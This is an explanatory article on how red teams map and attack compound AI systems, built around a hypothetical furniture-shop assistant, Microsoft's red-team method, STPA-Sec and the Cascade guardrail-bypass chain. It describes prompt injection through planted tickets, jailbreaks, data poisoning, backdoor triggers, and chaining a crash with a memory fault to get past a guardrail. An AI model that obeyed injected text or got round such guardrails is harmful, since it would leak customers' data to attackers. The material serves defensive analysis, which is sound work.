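# How attackers and red teams reason about AI systems: mapping dependencies, exploiting ambiguity and chaining compromises

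## AI systems as sets of connected components

An AI product usually combines one or more trained models with a good deal of ordinary software, such as databases, filters, connections to email or payment services, and the packages and servers they all run on. Researchers call such a product a *compound AI system*. A *red team* attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. If it examines only the model, it will miss much of a compound system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that real attackers ignore the line between AI and other software and attack whichever part is weakest, so a team that tests only one side fails to imitate them.

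To find a system's weakest point, attackers and red teams need a map of its dependencies. A *dependency* is anything a component relies on to work correctly, such as a package, a dataset, a model, an outside service or a credential (a password or key that proves a right of access). *Dependency mapping* means recording which components rely on which others, and what each one trusts the others to do. *Cascade* (2026), a study of attacks on compound systems, sorts the components into three layers. The application layer contains models, agents and the databases they search. The software layer below it contains frameworks, libraries and device drivers, and the hardware layer at the bottom contains graphics processors, storage and the links between machines.

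### One request through a support assistant

Suppose an online furniture shop runs a customer-support assistant on its website. A customer writes that her table arrived with a cracked leg, asks whether she can return it, and wants the answer by email.

Her browser sends the message to the shop's web server along with a session token, a temporary key that stands in for her password. The server checks the token and looks up which orders she may see. The message then passes through a *guardrail*, a separate model or filter that checks the inputs or outputs of another model. This guardrail blocks abuse and anything unrelated to furniture. Next, an ordinary program called the orchestrator searches the document store for passages relevant to the question. The store holds the returns policy, product manuals and a few years of support tickets. The orchestrator combines the shop's standing instructions,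 the retrieved passages, the order record and the customer's message into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the language model.

The model's output is also text. It may be an answer for the customer or a request, in an agreed format, to use a tool. In this case, it is a request to use the email tool, with an address and a message. A guardrail checks the wording, and the orchestrator sends the email with the shop's own mail credentials.

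At several points on this route, data or control passes between parties with different privileges. Security engineers call each of these points a *trust boundary*. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter from No Starch Press, divides a similar product into three zones: low trust for the user and browser, medium trust for the interface that receives requests, and high trust for the databases and the model, where the operator can reasonably assume that the data is accurate. That assumption fails for the furniture shop, because its document store is in the high-trust zone but includes text written by anyone who has filed a ticket. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, places a boundary where outside text enters the prompt, and advises operators to treat web pages, uploaded files and emails as hostile there. It places another between the model and its tools,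 where software should check each output before acting on it.

The prompt is the awkward boundary because it doesn't keep commands and data in separate fields, as a conventional program can. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the same natural language in a prompt can carry the user's intent, untrusted evidence, instructions and social manipulation at once. The survey recommends letting the model propose actions, but never leaving it as the only component that decides whether a tool runs or private data leaves the system.

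Guardrails also cannot help with inputs that bypass them. The company Rein Security claims to have found an example in March 2026. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, Rein's researchers began their attack on a shopping assistant at its search field, which had weaker filtering than its chat box. Rein Security has not named the retailer, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

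### One model update from training data to release

Every few months the shop retrains its model on recent conversations. A collection service gathers the transcripts and a script cleans them. An engineer downloads a base model and some open-source libraries, trains the model further on the transcripts, tests it on a set of questions, and saves the result as a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Automated jobs called the *build pipeline* then fetch the third-party packages that the assistant's code needs, bundle them with the code and the new weights, run tests, and use a stored credential to publish the bundle to the live servers.

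In an introduction to its AI red team, NVIDIA observes that each phase of such a process depends on the one before, so a compromise of any part is likely to affect the rest. The weights file, for example, moves from the engineers' experimental environment, where controls are loose, to the live one, and some common weight formats can run code when a program opens them. One control NVIDIA describes is to block those formats outside development and have engineers convert every model to a safer format before release.

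Packages also cross a boundary, and in most companies they do so far more often than models. No Starch Press describes a scenario in which attackers breach the developer of a document-store product, and the customer's automatic updates then install the tampered version. The attackers never touch the customer's systems directly, because a trusted update channel delivers their code.

The assumptions in the furniture shop, most of which nobody there has ever written down, look roughly like this:

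| Component | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|
| Web server | The session token belongs to the person typing |
| Guardrail | Every input passes through it, and the model will interpret the text as the guardrail did |
| Document store | The people who wrote its contents were honest and entitled to do so |
| Model | Instructions in the prompt come from someone with the right to give them |
| Email tool | A request from the model reflects what the customer or the shop wanted |
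| Third-party packages | Their maintainers' accounts, and the packages they rely on in turn, are in the right hands |
| Build pipeline | The code, packages and weights it receives are the ones the engineers approved |
| Live servers | Whatever the pipeline publishes is safe to run |

The assumption behind the email tool has already failed in practice. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) reports that the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire got customer-service chatbots to send phishing emails from a company's own address through the feature that emails customers a transcript of their chat.

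### Four basic attacks

A *prompt injection* is text, placed in material a model reads, that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In the shop, a stranger files a ticket containing a sentence addressed to the assistant. Weeks later, a search brings up the ticket, and the assistant emails another customer's details to the stranger.

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a customer presents a request for a threatening letter as part of a story, and the assistant writes the letter.

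*Data poisoning* means altering training data, or data a model retrieves, to change the model's behaviour. For example, a competitor might file several hundred fake complaints about one sofa so that, after the next retraining, the assistant advises customers against buying it.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an assistant might handle refunds correctly in every test but approve any claim that mentions a certain non-existent product code, because someone planted examples of this in its training transcripts.

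These attacks require very different levels of access. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) arrange attacks by the access they require. A jailbreak needs only the input box, so anyone can try one. Poisoning the training data requires access to the data or the training process, so they consider an insider or a state the more likely attacker. That holds for a laboratory that guards its data, but if a shop retrains its model on its own support tickets, anyone who submits a ticket can add to the training data.

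Prompt injection is the attack that most concerns operators of assistants with tools. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes weaknesses in agents from Salesforce, a business-software company, that exposed customer records. Injected text steered the agent, and the data left through DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. Criminals are also developing their own tools for injecting instructions through material that agents read, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

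Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known remedy, whereas a small change to the code often fixes a conventional bug. They add that conventional computing also has unpatchable flaws, such as the Spectre weaknesses in processors, which engineers manage by blocking particular exploits and adding layers of defence. More broadly, they argue that components that are each safe alone can fail together, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they use the right controls.

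### Where red teaming came from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the United States, red teaming took shape during the Cold War. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes one exercise at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. A RED team of five played the Soviet Union, a BLUE team played the United States and Norway, and a CONTROL team played everyone else and ruled on what happened.

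Computer security took up the idea when several users began to share one machine. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, recount that RAND staff tried to break into early shared systems for the government, and that in 1972 an Air Force panel reported that "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they tried to bypass a system's controls. *Keep telling yourself*, a Sandia National Laboratories press release from about 2000, describes similar success. The laboratory's red team claimed to have defeated 35 out of 35 systems, some by actual intrusion and some by a mock attack. One member said of the team's method, "We may use their security against them."

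For machine learning, this step came later. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red-team exercises against learning systems when attacking a model still took specialist skill. Chat interfaces made that skill unnecessary in late 2022. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were breaking language models that winter, before most formal red teams for these models existed. The interviewees included professors, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm.

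Red teaming differs from running a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them. Verma and colleagues compare a benchmark to the routine tests that programmers rerun after each change, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. The furniture shop can run the same thousand questions on two versions of its model and compare the scores, but questions typed into the chat box will never reveal that the search field bypasses the filter. A red team may find the bypass in an afternoon, but that finding won't show how often the system fails in ordinary use.

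Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red teaming for concentrating on flaws in single models and neglecting the systems around them. Published work at least partly supports this criticism, though companies may well do more than they publish. A review that Sinha and colleagues draw on covered 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. None of the conventional papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system or exploiting its ordinary software.

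### Attack graphs and kill chains

An *attack chain* is a sequence of steps in which each step gives the attacker what the next one needs. The stranger's ticket starts a short chain. Filing the ticket puts text in the document store, a search puts that text in a prompt, the model responds with a request to send an email, and the email tool delivers the data.

An *attack graph* shows many such chains at once. Each point is a state the attacker can reach, such as "has text in the document store" or "holds the publishing credential", and each arrow is a step from one state to another. In the shop's graph, the ticket route would be one path to the customers' data. Another would start from a package maintainer's stolen account and go through the build pipeline to the live servers. The graph helps a defender look for steps that are easy to remove. If the email tool can write only to the address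 on the customer's account, the ticket route loses its last step, whatever the model outputs. The Salesforce case shows why defenders should also look for other exits, since a rule about email doesn't restrict DNS.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applies a related method, the attack–defence tree, to a healthcare assistant. The tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below, with defences attached to the steps they block. The study first maps the assistant's components, data flows and trust boundaries, because these determine where defences can be placed.

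A *kill chain* is a more general scheme that describes attacks as a standard sequence of stages, on the reasoning that a defender who stops one necessary stage stops the attack. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has a similar list of stages, from reconnaissance and initial access to data theft and other damage. Such a list can serve as a checklist for any product, but only a graph of the particular system shows which steps connect. The probability that the whole attack succeeds depends on the probability of each step and on how much the steps affect one another.

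Four questions help in analysing a real attack on an AI product. The first is what the attacker mapped, including dependencies that the owner had never recorded. The second is what was ambiguous. Often two components interpret an input, a name or a rule differently, or no one has defined it. The shop's engineers, for example, used the ticket as a record, but the model treated it as an instruction. Sometimes the ambiguity is in the model itself, when its training data or written rules fit several behaviours. The third question is what each step gave the attacker, such as a credential, a place to put text or a chance to run code, and why the next component accepted it. The fourth is which control, at which boundary, would have broken the chain, and whether the owner could have known beforehand that it belonged there.

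## How Microsoft's red team maps a product before testing it

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and at first it mostly looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that fooled older kinds of machine-learning model. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products. Some were standalone models, and others were assistants and plugins that connect a model to other software. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the team's method in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*.

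The team describes every attack under the same five headings: system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. The actor is the person the team imitates, who need not be an attacker. In one operation the team played users in distress who turn to a chatbot for help, because a chatbot can harm such people without anyone intending it. The team takes its names for techniques, where it can, from MITRE ATLAS and from MITRE ATT&CK, a similar catalogue of attacks on conventional systems.

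Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with impact, the last item on the form. A team first asks what damage the product could do, given its capabilities and where people will use it, then works backwards to the ways someone could cause that damage. A model needs less scrutiny when it helps novelists than when it summarises patients' records. Capability matters because some attacks only work on strong models. For example, larger models can often read base64, an encoding that turns data into ordinary letters and digits, so an attacker can hide an instruction in it. If a smaller model can't decode the text, testing it for this attack wastes the team's time.

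### An outdated video component

One of the paper's five case studies covers a video-processing application that used generative AI. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source program for reading and converting video. That version allowed *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets a server to send network requests for them. Because the server is inside the company's network, other machines there may accept requests that they would reject from the internet.

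| Heading | What it covers | The video application |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole product under test | A video-processing application, including FFmpeg and the servers around it |
| Actor | The person the team imitates | A hostile user who can upload a file |
| Techniques | The stages of the attack and the method at each stage | Scan the services behind the application, upload a malicious video file, read details of internal resources in the response |
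| Weakness | The flaw that lets the attack work | Server-side request forgery in the old version of FFmpeg |
| Impact | The resulting damage | Privileges that an uploader should not have |

No step depended on a model's behaviour, so testing the model alone would have missed the flaw. The uploaded file was ambiguous because the application accepted it as a video, but it could also direct FFmpeg to other addresses. The team learned from the scan where to send the file, the file triggered a request from inside the network, and the response carried information back out. Bullwinkel and colleagues write only that an attacker could "potentially" reach internal resources, so it's unclear how far the team got.

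The product's engineers updated FFmpeg to remove a known flaw and moved it into an isolated environment with no access to network resources. The isolation also guards against similar flaws that nobody has found yet, because FFmpeg can no longer pass an attacker's requests to the internal network. A list of the application's packages and their versions would have shown the old copy of FFmpeg, so the engineers could have known beforehand that they needed both controls.

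Another operation depended on the model. The team first learned the names of internal functions by using prompt injections in languages that are rare in training data. It then planted text that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. People wrote these injections by hand, whereas the Cascade study tried to automate the search for such chains.

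### The limits of one company's account

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their own employer's products and leave most of them unnamed, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. Their paper is good evidence that a serious conventional flaw can survive in an AI product at a large software company, and that a red team can find it by looking beyond the model. It can't show how common such flaws are, because its five case studies were selected from more than 80 operations and it gives no count of the weaknesses the team found. One chart breaks down the operations by year and by whether they looked for security flaws or harmful content, but it shows only what the team looked for.

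The same caution applies to the team's claim that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, or better. It may well be true, but the team publishes no comparison of success rates. PyRIT, an open-source program the team wrote, could help to produce one. It can run an attack in many variations, which helps testers estimate how often a failure will occur when a model responds differently to the same prompt.

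### Starting from losses

A red team has to think of an attack before describing it under Microsoft's headings. STPA-Sec, by contrast, considers the attacker last. It extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use in aviation and other high-risk industries to find out how a system could cause harm.

The analysis has four steps. The analysts first list the losses the owner cannot accept and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, showing which part gives commands to which and what feedback it receives. Next they ask when each command, or *control action*, would be unsafe. Finally they look for scenarios that could cause the unsafe action. Ordinary STPA considers accidents and design errors at this step, and STPA-Sec adds deliberate attacks.

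One reason to work in this order is that a loss can occur when nothing has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes how an AI model can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a loss. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with no attacker. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for a time that clashes with a work meeting. A calendar agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent emails the user's colleagues the reason for the change.

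Doshi and colleagues use this case to derive rules for software outside the model to enforce. For example, an email must exclude anything private to people other than its recipient, and every change to a meeting must produce one email to each attendee. They checked the rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems. Its analyser, which searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length, quickly found a leak in the system without the rules but found none once they were added. They tested only a formal model and had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent. The rules also depend on accurate labels, because the software would not stop the email if nobody had marked the appointment as private.

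### Both methods at the furniture shop

Suppose the furniture shop from the previous section also lets customers upload photos of damaged goods. A red team using Microsoft's headings might choose exposure of customer records as the impact, then list where outsiders can submit data to the system: the chat box, the search field, the ticket form and the photo upload. The photo upload resembles the video case, so the team would soon check the version of the library that opens the photos. It would also find the malicious ticket. In that attack, the actor is a stranger, the technique is prompt injection, and the weakness is that the orchestrator puts the stranger's text in the same prompt as the shop's instructions.

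Analysts using STPA-Sec might begin with three losses: a customer's details reach someone else, the shop pays refunds it doesn't owe, and a customer with a valid claim misses the deadline for returning a table. Sending an email is a control action that could cause any of them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) offers a checklist for this step, which asks what happens if an action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. Three of its entries produce these results for the shop's email tool:

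| Unsafe action | Loss | Cause without an attacker | Cause with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends no email | The customer misses the deadline | The guardrail mistakes an angry complaint for abuse | Someone floods the assistant with requests until it stops responding |
| The email contains the wrong details | Another customer's address leaks | The search returns an old ticket with an address in it, and the model copies it | A planted ticket instructs the model to include the address |
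| The email goes out before the order check | The shop promises a refund it doesn't owe | The order lookup fails and the model answers anyway | A customer persuades the model that staff have already checked |

The leaked address shows most clearly how the methods differ. Microsoft's headings quickly lead the team to the malicious ticket, while STPA-Sec leads analysts to the design's lack of any check on whether a recipient is entitled to see an email's contents. Filtering malicious tickets would not stop the accidental leak, but checking each outgoing email could stop both the accidental and the malicious leak.

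Analysts using STPA-Sec could easily overlook the photo library at first. The library gives no commands, so it may not appear in their diagram, and they would reach it only when they asked how an attacker could take over the server. The methods overlap more than their starting points suggest. Microsoft's team recommends beginning with impacts and sometimes plays a harmless user, so it could also find the accidental leak. But the team would have to choose that scenario, whereas analysts following the STPA-Sec checklist have to consider that possibility for every command.

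*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes a wargame in which both sides tried STPA-Sec. A blue team designed the defences of a drone swarm that guards a military base under one human operator. A red team with incomplete knowledge of the design looked for ways to defeat it. Both teams listed the same four losses, but the blue team put loss of life first and the red team put loss of sensitive information first.

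The red team proposed 21 attacks. Blue had failed to anticipate 11 of them, and ten were at least partly successful. In one failed attack, intruders disguised themselves as friendly troops, but blue's system recognised its own side by machine-readable tags. One successful attack exploited a feature that worked as intended. The drones automatically left their route to investigate unclear signals, so red proposed creating such signals away from the real intruders, and blue had no defence. The exercise shows that a red team can use STPA-Sec without seeing the full design, but not that the method finds more than ordinary red teaming, since no other team attempted the same task without it. The exercise was also a wargame, and Walsh and colleagues concluded that only practical testing could settle whether printed patterns would hide people from the drones' vision model, as one attack proposed.

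### The dispute over what to test

People were complaining that researchers study the wrong attacks before most red teams for language models existed. Much academic work assumes that attackers can compute gradients. A gradient measures how a small change to each part of an input would alter a model's output, and an attacker can use it to adjust an image or a text until the model gets it wrong. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for criminals doing this in a public database of AI incidents and found no examples.

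They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector had returned uncertain results for about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among the pages they examined by hand, they found simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. A third case, Facebook's spam filter, had four layers that mixed machine learning with other methods. A spammer had to get past all four, so an attack that fooled one model might achieve nothing.

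Apruzzese and colleagues also criticise how researchers measure the effort and expense of an attack. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Counting only queries leaves out the time the winners took. Four leading security conferences published 1,549 papers between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 that dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them, only three gave any cost in dollars.

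The title of their paper claims more than their evidence supports, as they acknowledge: "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!" A finished phishing page may not show how it was made. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies their argument to network intrusion detection systems, whose models outsiders can rarely see or query. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) does use gradients, but grants that a real attacker might try random changes instead. It argues that such an attacker would follow much the same strategy. On that view, a gradient attack is a useful way to simulate a patient attacker, even if real attackers never use one.

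Bullwinkel and colleagues agree with Apruzzese and recommend trying simple techniques first. Majumdar and colleagues cite Microsoft's paper to support their complaint that red teams concentrate on models. They argue that red teaming was originally meant to question plans, but companies now use it to test what they have already built. They want it to cover seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement, and to include lawyers and managers as well as engineers. At the furniture shop, such a team would have asked whether the assistant needed an email tool at all, before anyone built it.

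Red teaming then risks coming to mean almost any kind of scrutiny. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Majumdar and colleagues partly answer this concern by treating red teaming as one part of a wider testing programme and by separating work on the model from work on the system. Even so, a team with seven stages to question could easily do all of them superficially, whereas the FFmpeg case required someone to scan a particular server.

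Sinha and colleagues propose, more narrowly, treating AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming. Before they start, conventional teams agree with the system's owner on rules of engagement, which set out what they may attack and how they will report what they find. AI teams often lack such rules, and Sinha and colleagues think extending the existing ones would take less work than inventing others. They point out that security testers have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

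One objection is that AI, unlike those technologies, learns its behaviour from data. Sinha and colleagues concede that AI failures can be hard to predict and explain, and that a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, would itself be the adversary. They reply that conventional security also deals with insider threats and with software whose workings testers cannot see. Majumdar and colleagues are less confident. They want AI teams to learn from cybersecurity, but warn that its practices may not transfer to systems whose behaviour varies between runs.

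Others conclude from these differences that AI needs its own institutions. According to Sinha and colleagues, they want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward programmes for the people who find them. They fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the technology is still changing quickly. Majumdar and colleagues, who favour such centres, describe one that would tag each report so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model. The main argument for such a centre is that a flaw in one model may also exist in others.

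Sinha and colleagues reply that the people who defend AI and those who defend ordinary software should work together, since attackers don't separate the two. Yet one of their examples also supports the other side. Researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told the company, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues blame poor coordination, which a reporting centre for AI could also have improved. Fixing the FFmpeg flaw required no new institution, because a corrected version already existed. But no single maintainer can correct a weakness shared by several companies' models, so this example supports a dedicated reporting centre more strongly than it supports separate red teams.

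*AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (Van Tuyl, 2026) agrees with Microsoft's account on the importance of the software around the model. Van Tuyl runs the services division of SpecterOps, a security consultancy. He says most organisations build applications around someone else's model, usually a chatbot connected to internal documents, email or customer records. His consultants mostly find familiar mistakes, such as accounts and access tokens with more privileges than they need. He gives no figures, and his company sells this kind of test, so his account is weak evidence about firms in general.

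Van Tuyl considers prompt injection the main novelty, and it has changed how his consultants work. A conventional flaw usually behaves the same way each time, but an injected instruction may work once and then fail. He advises testers to record every input and output and to repeat each attack several times, since one success doesn't show how reliable the attack is.

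## How the Cascade study combined software, hardware and model flaws

Van Tuyl's advice to repeat each attack several times is harder to follow when an attack has several steps, any of which can fail. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, March 2026) combines a software flaw, a hardware fault and a jailbreak into one attack and estimates that it would succeed 57% to 77% of the time, depending on the variant.

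Cascade is also the name of their program, which searches for such chains. It takes three inputs: the design of the product, the attacker's goal and the attacker's capabilities. A goal is a breach of one of five security properties, which would apply to the furniture shop like this:

| Property | What it requires | A breach at the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | No component leaks what its owner keeps secret | The assistant reveals another customer's address |
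| Integrity | Nobody alters a component or the data passing between components | A stranger rewrites the returns policy in the document store |
| Safety | The product doesn't produce harmful or incorrect content | The assistant writes a threatening letter |
| Availability | Nobody interferes with the running of the product | A flood of requests stops the order lookup |
| Authorisation | Nobody gains access beyond what the owner granted | A customer obtains the credential that publishes new releases |

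The properties overlap. The stranger who rewrites the returns policy breaches integrity, and probably authorisation as well. This could matter because the program uses the goal to shortlist attacks, so a flaw filed under one property may not come up in a search for another.

Attackers also come in three grades of capability. A *remote attacker* can only send queries or add files, and can't see the product's inner workings. A *privileged attacker* controls some part of it, such as the training data, the database or the store of tools. A *hardware attacker* can observe or disturb the machines that run it. For the furniture shop, these might be a customer, a thief with an engineer's password, and someone who rents computing time on the same cloud machine.

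An attacker can gain a higher level of access during an attack. Poisoning a document store normally requires permission to write to it, which a remote attacker may lack. Banerjee and colleagues report that their program identified a known flaw in LangChain, a popular framework for building AI products, that let a remote attacker change a database through a crafted prompt and so gain the access needed for poisoning.

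### The search loop

The program draws on a collection of published attacks, which the Cascade study calls gadgets. The collection covers 100 papers on attacks against models, 100 entries from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known software flaws, and a number of attacks on hardware.

A language model first outlines a chain, such as disabling a filter and then jailbreaking the model behind it. The program then looks for gadgets that fit the product's components and tests them within a fixed budget. If a gadget fails, the program sends the result back to the language model, which tries another. Finally, the program runs the surviving chains against the product itself and compares their success rates. It stops when a chain works or time runs out.

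Banerjee and colleagues don't report how many chains the program tried, how often it ran out of time, or whether a human team would have found the same chains. So their examples are better evidence that these flaws can be combined than that the program is good at finding combinations.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) provides some indirect evidence of how well language models handle this kind of task. It compares attack graphs drawn by language models with graphs drawn by human experts. For one exercise, GPT-4o drew only four points and left out much of the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 drew eight and included all the essential information, along with the trial and error. Both models are now old. Describing an attack is also easier than inventing one, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about the quality of the proposals in Cascade's loop.

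### An attack in three steps

The main demonstration concerns a product with three AI components. A *query enhancer* rewrites the user's message to make it clearer, a guardrail checks it, and a generator writes the answer. The enhancer hinders many jailbreaks by changing the exact wording they depend on, and the guardrail blocks requests that look harmful. In a preliminary test, the guardrail stopped 63% of the harmful prompts that a small generator failed to refuse.

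In the first step, the attacker uses a flaw in ordinary software to crash the query enhancer. Designers often make this component optional because the product can answer without it, so the message goes straight to the guardrail. In the second step, a fault alters the guardrail's copy of the message in memory, and the guardrail classifies a harmful request as safe. The fault doesn't change the generator's separate copy, so in the third step the generator receives the jailbreak exactly as the attacker wrote it and produces the harmful answer.

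Two ambiguities make this possible. The first is the enhancer's role. The designers regarded it as a way to improve answers, but it also worked as a security control, and nobody had decided what should happen to that second function when the enhancer crashed. The second is what the guardrail's approval covers. The product applies it to the message the generator receives, although the guardrail checked a different copy.

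A control *fails open* if requests pass through when it breaks, and *fails closed* if they stop. If the furniture shop's guardrail fails open, anyone who can crash it can bypass it. If it fails closed, the same person can shut down customer service. The shop should probably accept the risk of a shutdown for the guardrail, but a component that only suggests matching chairs can safely fail open.

The query enhancer is harder to classify because it looks like the chair component but also does part of the guardrail's job. The owner could check this beforehand by switching off each optional component in turn and repeating the red team's tests. If jailbreaks succeed more often without the enhancer, it is a security control, and the product should stop or fall back on a stricter filter when the enhancer crashes.

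Retraining the guardrail would not prevent the second step, because the fault occurs in the machine's memory. Running the guardrail on machines not shared with outside customers would remove the attacker's opportunity in this scenario. A separate check on the generator's answer would also help. The Cascade study includes such a check in its general description of an AI product, but its demonstration attacks only the guardrail that reads the prompt.

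### Multiplying the success rates

For the first variant of the attack, Banerjee and colleagues give a rate of 97.3% for causing the memory fault, 82% for getting past the guardrail once the fault has occurred, and 82% for the jailbreak. They multiply the three:

0.973 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.654

Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. If they aren't, the second rate should be measured only among attempts that passed the first step, and the third only among attempts that passed both. The researchers measured the guardrail and the jailbreak separately, so they don't have those figures.

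If the three steps are not independent, the same three rates are consistent with an overall success rate anywhere from 61.3% to 82%. The steps fail 2.7%, 18% and 18% of the time. The overall success rate is lowest if no two failures ever occur on the same attempt, because 38.7% of attempts then fail. It is highest if the failures overlap as much as possible, in which case only 18% of attempts fail.

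A rate of 82% on 50 prompts means that 41 worked and nine didn't. Suppose the guardrail test and the jailbreak test used the same 50 prompts. Then 41 would get through both if the same nine failed each time, but only 32 would if a different nine failed each test.

There are reasons to expect some dependence, but they may not shift the estimate in the same direction. The first variant worked less well on prompts with several suspicious words, and those prompts may also be harder to jailbreak. If so, the failures would tend to coincide, and 0.654 would be too low. But the jailbreak also adds text to the prompt, and the guardrail would have to judge the longer version. If the researchers measured the guardrail on the plain prompts, its rate may not hold for the complete attack.

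Network security has had this problem for years. Wang, Islam and colleagues set out to calculate the likelihood of attacks that combine several flaws in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*. In a thesis on combining the severity scores of individual flaws, Cheng criticizes most methods for either ignoring the dependence between flaws or modeling it arbitrarily.

### What the estimate leaves out

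The largest gap in the calculation is the lack of a success rate for the first step, crashing the query enhancer. Banerjee and colleagues list several flaws that could cause the crash, but in effect they assume that the attempt always succeeds. If it succeeded half the time, independently of the other steps, the result would fall from 0.654 to 0.327.

The Cascade study also assumes that the attacker knows the product's design and can run programs on the same physical machine as the guardrail. Multiplying the three rates does not account for the chance that either assumption is false. Earlier research has shown that attackers can sometimes get their programs onto the same machine as a target's in a public cloud, but a company that runs its guardrail on its own servers would not face this attack from an outside tenant.

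The 97.3% rate comes from another team's work on memory faults, and a second borrowed rate, 99.3%, gives slightly higher totals. Those rates may not apply to the machine that runs a particular guardrail, or to the part of its memory that the attacker needs to change. The researchers say that targeting memory this precisely is difficult in practice. They seem to have simulated the corrupted memory in software, since the fault-injection tool they cite alters a model's values while the model runs.

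Two of the three variants require the attacker to hit particular words. The third, which has no such requirement, got past the guardrail 94% of the time, raising the total to 0.75. This is the more worrying result, if the simulation matches what happens in real memory.

Fifty prompts is also a small test. Even if the prompts were a random sample of harmful requests, 41 successful jailbreaks out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 69% to 90%. The researchers give the jailbreak rate as 80% in one place and 82% in another, though 41 out of 50 is 82%.

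Another problem is that some of the 41 successful jailbreaks may be weak. The study counted a prompt as a success if a search program found text to add to it. But the program also scored how reliably that text would work, and the researchers say that text with poor scores rarely succeeded.

The search took about two hours per prompt on four graphics processors and needed access to the model's weights. If the weights were secret, the attacker would have to develop the text on a public model and hope that it also worked on the target. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which this succeeded, but they don't report testing it in their own chain. The search also uses gradients, so Apruzzese and colleagues' doubts about attackers who compute gradients apply here too.

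The 65.4% figure is best read as a rough estimate for an attacker who already shares the guardrail's machine, knows the product's design and has crashed the enhancer. The study's evidence is stronger for its qualitative claim that a guardrail depends on the software and hardware beneath it.

### From single chains to attack graphs

An attacker may have several routes to the same goal. If the routes are independent, the attack fails only when all of them fail. With success rates p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance that at least one route works is:

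1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Two independent routes that each work 30% of the time thus give the attacker a 51% chance.

However, routes through one product usually share steps. Suppose the attacker had two independent ways to corrupt the guardrail's copy of the message, each as effective as the published one, and then used the same jailbreak. The chance that at least one of them gets past the guardrail is 0.96, and multiplying that by the jailbreak's success rate of 0.82 gives 0.79. Treating the two chains as independent would give 0.88, which is too high because both chains need a jailbreak that works on only 82% of prompts.

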